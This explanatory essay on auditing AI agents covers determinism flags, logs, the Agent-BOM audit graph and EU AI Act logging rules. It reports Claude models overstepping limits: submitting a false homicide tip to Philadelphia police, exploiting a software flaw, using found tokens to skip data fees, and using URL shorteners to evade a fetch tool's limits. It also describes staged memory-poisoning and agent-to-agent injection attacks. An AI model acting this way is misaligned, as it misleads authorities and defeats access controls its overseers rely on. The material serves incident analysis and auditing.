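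Even an honestly measured determinism flag can be wrong for a rare kind of request. If 1% of refunds are partial returns on large orders, a random sample of 300 refunds contains about three. If the agent handles such a request differently in 5% of runs, two runs differ with a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. When each of the three is run twice, all three pairs therefore match about 74% of the time. The flag would then be right for refunds in general but wrong for partial returns on large orders. An investigator should therefore rerun the disputed request many times, whatever its flag.

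The opposite error is to write "not expected to repeat" for a fault that repeats every time. The shop would treat the overpayment as bad luck, and all 40 instances would keep overpaying.

### The false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used URL shorteners to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool.

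One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, at 11:27 p.m., it filled in a tip form about an unsolved homicide. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street that the page mentioned, though the page didn't describe the perpetrator. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

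Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" tests like this one until last. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that, according to police, Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

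The tip gave the police only a date, a time and a few sentences in the first person. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, and nothing in the message indicated that a model had written it. A filter marked the notification email as spam, and nobody read it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records.

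The attribution therefore came entirely from Anthropic, whose records connected the words to Claude Haiku 4.5 and to a particular test. The police could confirm that a matching tip existed, but they had to rely on the company whose conduct was in question for the claim that this model wrote it. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

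Neither identity binding nor a determinism flag would have prevented the tip, since a model with a valid credential can still submit a form. The police could have used a signed identifier on the submission to find out whom to call, but only if somebody had read it, and a form for anonymous witnesses is poorly suited to requiring identification. Clearer instructions might have done more to prevent it. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that Anthropic thinks some of the failures could probably have been avoided if the tests had specified the targets, permitted actions and network limits.

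In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. In a separate project, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Such tokens work for whoever holds them, so the servers' logs may well have attributed these requests to the map and the dashboard rather than to the model.

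Keeping transcripts also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find what is in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers separate cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A separate log field for actions that affect outside systems would make such searches much easier.

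### Tracing an action through a graph

The cause of an action may be in a different session, or in a different agent, so reading one transcript may not be enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a format for connecting the pieces, which they published in May. They call it Agent-BOM, for "bill of materials", after the lists of components that software companies keep. It represents a system $S$ as a graph:

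$$B_S = (A, V, E, \alpha)$$

$A$ is the set of agents. $V$ is the set of nodes, which are split into two layers. The static layer contains things that last, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains what happens during a task, such as outside inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. $E$ is the set of directed edges, such as "this action invoked that tool" or "this agent delegated to that one". $\alpha$ attaches attributes to nodes and edges, such as whether a source is trusted and whether a user confirmed an action.

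Under an audit rule, the auditor starts at a suspicious node or edge, traces backward to find where the problem came from and forward to see what it affected, and reports a violation only if a set of conditions holds. For the customer email that redirects a refund to a criminal's account, the audit would start at the payment tool, go back through the decision and the context to the email, and go forward to the completed payment. The rule for tool misuse applies because an untrusted source influenced the call and money went to the wrong place.

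Li and colleagues wrote one rule for each of the ten main agent risks listed by OWASP, a software-security organisation. They built the graph from live runs of OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model, and staged four attacks that together covered all ten risks.

In one attack, an outsider disguised a command to delete the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted the folder. The audit traced the deletion to the saved rule, and the saving of that rule to the outsider's message. In another attack, a malicious agent told a second agent to send emails without asking for confirmation. The second agent saved this as a user preference, and when a user later asked for an email, the agent sent it without asking for confirmation. The audit traced the email to the saved preference, and the preference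 to the malicious agent's instructions.

The audits reconstructed all four attacks. This is good evidence that the graph can represent such attacks, but weaker evidence that an investigator could find an unknown one, because Li and colleagues staged the attacks themselves and knew the answers. They report no false-alarm rate and no comparison with an auditor using ordinary logs. They also graded Agent-BOM and nine other kinds of record on six audit questions, and only Agent-BOM, their own system, got full marks on all six.

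Agent-BOM also assumes that the model and the system collecting the data are uncompromised, and that nobody can alter the stored records. It organises evidence but doesn't authenticate it, so it needs something like the shop's signed log to do that. If a framework doesn't report when the agent reads its memory, the path through that memory will be missing from Agent-BOM's record.

The chair overpayment would probably pass all ten rules, because there was no attacker and the order lookup was genuine. Li and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors from their aims. An investigator could still use the graph to see that the clerk's 480 and the order's 4,800 both reached the model, but it wouldn't show which of them influenced the reply. Changing one figure and rerunning the request did show that, because the step was repeatable. The attributes Li and colleagues list include authentication and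 integrity, but not repeatability.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

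These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments that postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products with their own EU safety rules.

Article 12 doesn't require an agent identifier, a signature or a delegation chain. It comes closest to requiring identity for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match and record the period of use, the reference database and the input that produced the match. An operator could argue that a log without instance names is not traceable enough for a system with 40 agents, but the Act leaves that open.

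The EU AI Act doesn't require repeatability. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which a system can do without always giving the same reply to the same request. Article 73, on serious incidents, is more useful to an investigator who wants to rerun a request. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

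Six months is a short time for an investigation. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests, which these retention rules wouldn't normally cover, but they are a useful comparison. A six-month log would still have included the Philadelphia tip when Anthropic found it after 72 days, but not the January break-in that Anthropic found in August.

### Objections to relying on the records

A hijacked agent still has a valid identity. When the criminal's email redirects the refund, every signature verifies and the log contains the clerk's name. A stronger credential won't help, because the attacker never needed the key. But investigators can use the identity to find instance 17's session, then the exact input, which includes the email. The identity also lets the shop block only that agent, and once the email is found, the shop can search the other agents' inputs for it. The shop can find the email only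 if it kept the input. If it kept only the identity, its records identify nobody but the clerk, who did nothing wrong.

A repeatable error is still an error, and it can do more damage than an erratic one. If the shop makes 1,000 refunds a day and 1% are partial returns on large orders, a fault that always occurs causes 10 overpayments a day. A fault that occurs one time in 20 causes one every two days. But the repeatable fault is far easier to catch. A single test with a partial return exposes it, whereas the shop would need 59 such tests for a 95% chance of seeing the erratic one:

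$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 95\%$$

A repair is also easier to confirm. None of this helps if nobody thinks to test a partial return, and high repeatability may make the shop so confident that it doesn't check.

Records usually show what an agent did but not why. In the case of the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic had the full transcript but could offer only a tentative explanation. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's view that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content", which it says may change with further analysis. In a related test, Claude was told to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Novaknown quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude submitted some of them by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. A log of the submissions alone would look the same whether Claude made a mistake or ignored its instructions.

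Reruns can answer the narrower question of which part of the input made the difference. Anthropic could repeat the web-page task on a copy of the police site, with and without a rule against submitting forms, and compare how often the model submits one. This would show whether the rule works, though not what the model was "thinking". Some decisions don't require knowing the reason, such as when the police discard a false tip that a model wrote.

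The objection that records can shift blame to the named user is harder to answer. The refund log lists the clerk in the `principal` field, and a hurried manager could read that as "the clerk refunded 4,800 euros". The full record clears the clerk because the stored input shows a request for 480 euros. It also shows that the shop set no limit for the agent and that the payment tool didn't require approval. Without a record, the clerk might find this harder to prove.

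But the shop holds the full record, and it may prefer to let the stored text expire and keep only the log entry, which has the clerk's name but not the clerk's words. A better design would record the amount the clerk requested in a separate field from the amount the agent paid. The shop should also give staff a right to see and copy the records of any incident in which their name appears. These are decisions about employment as much as software, and no credential or determinism flag can force an employer to make them.
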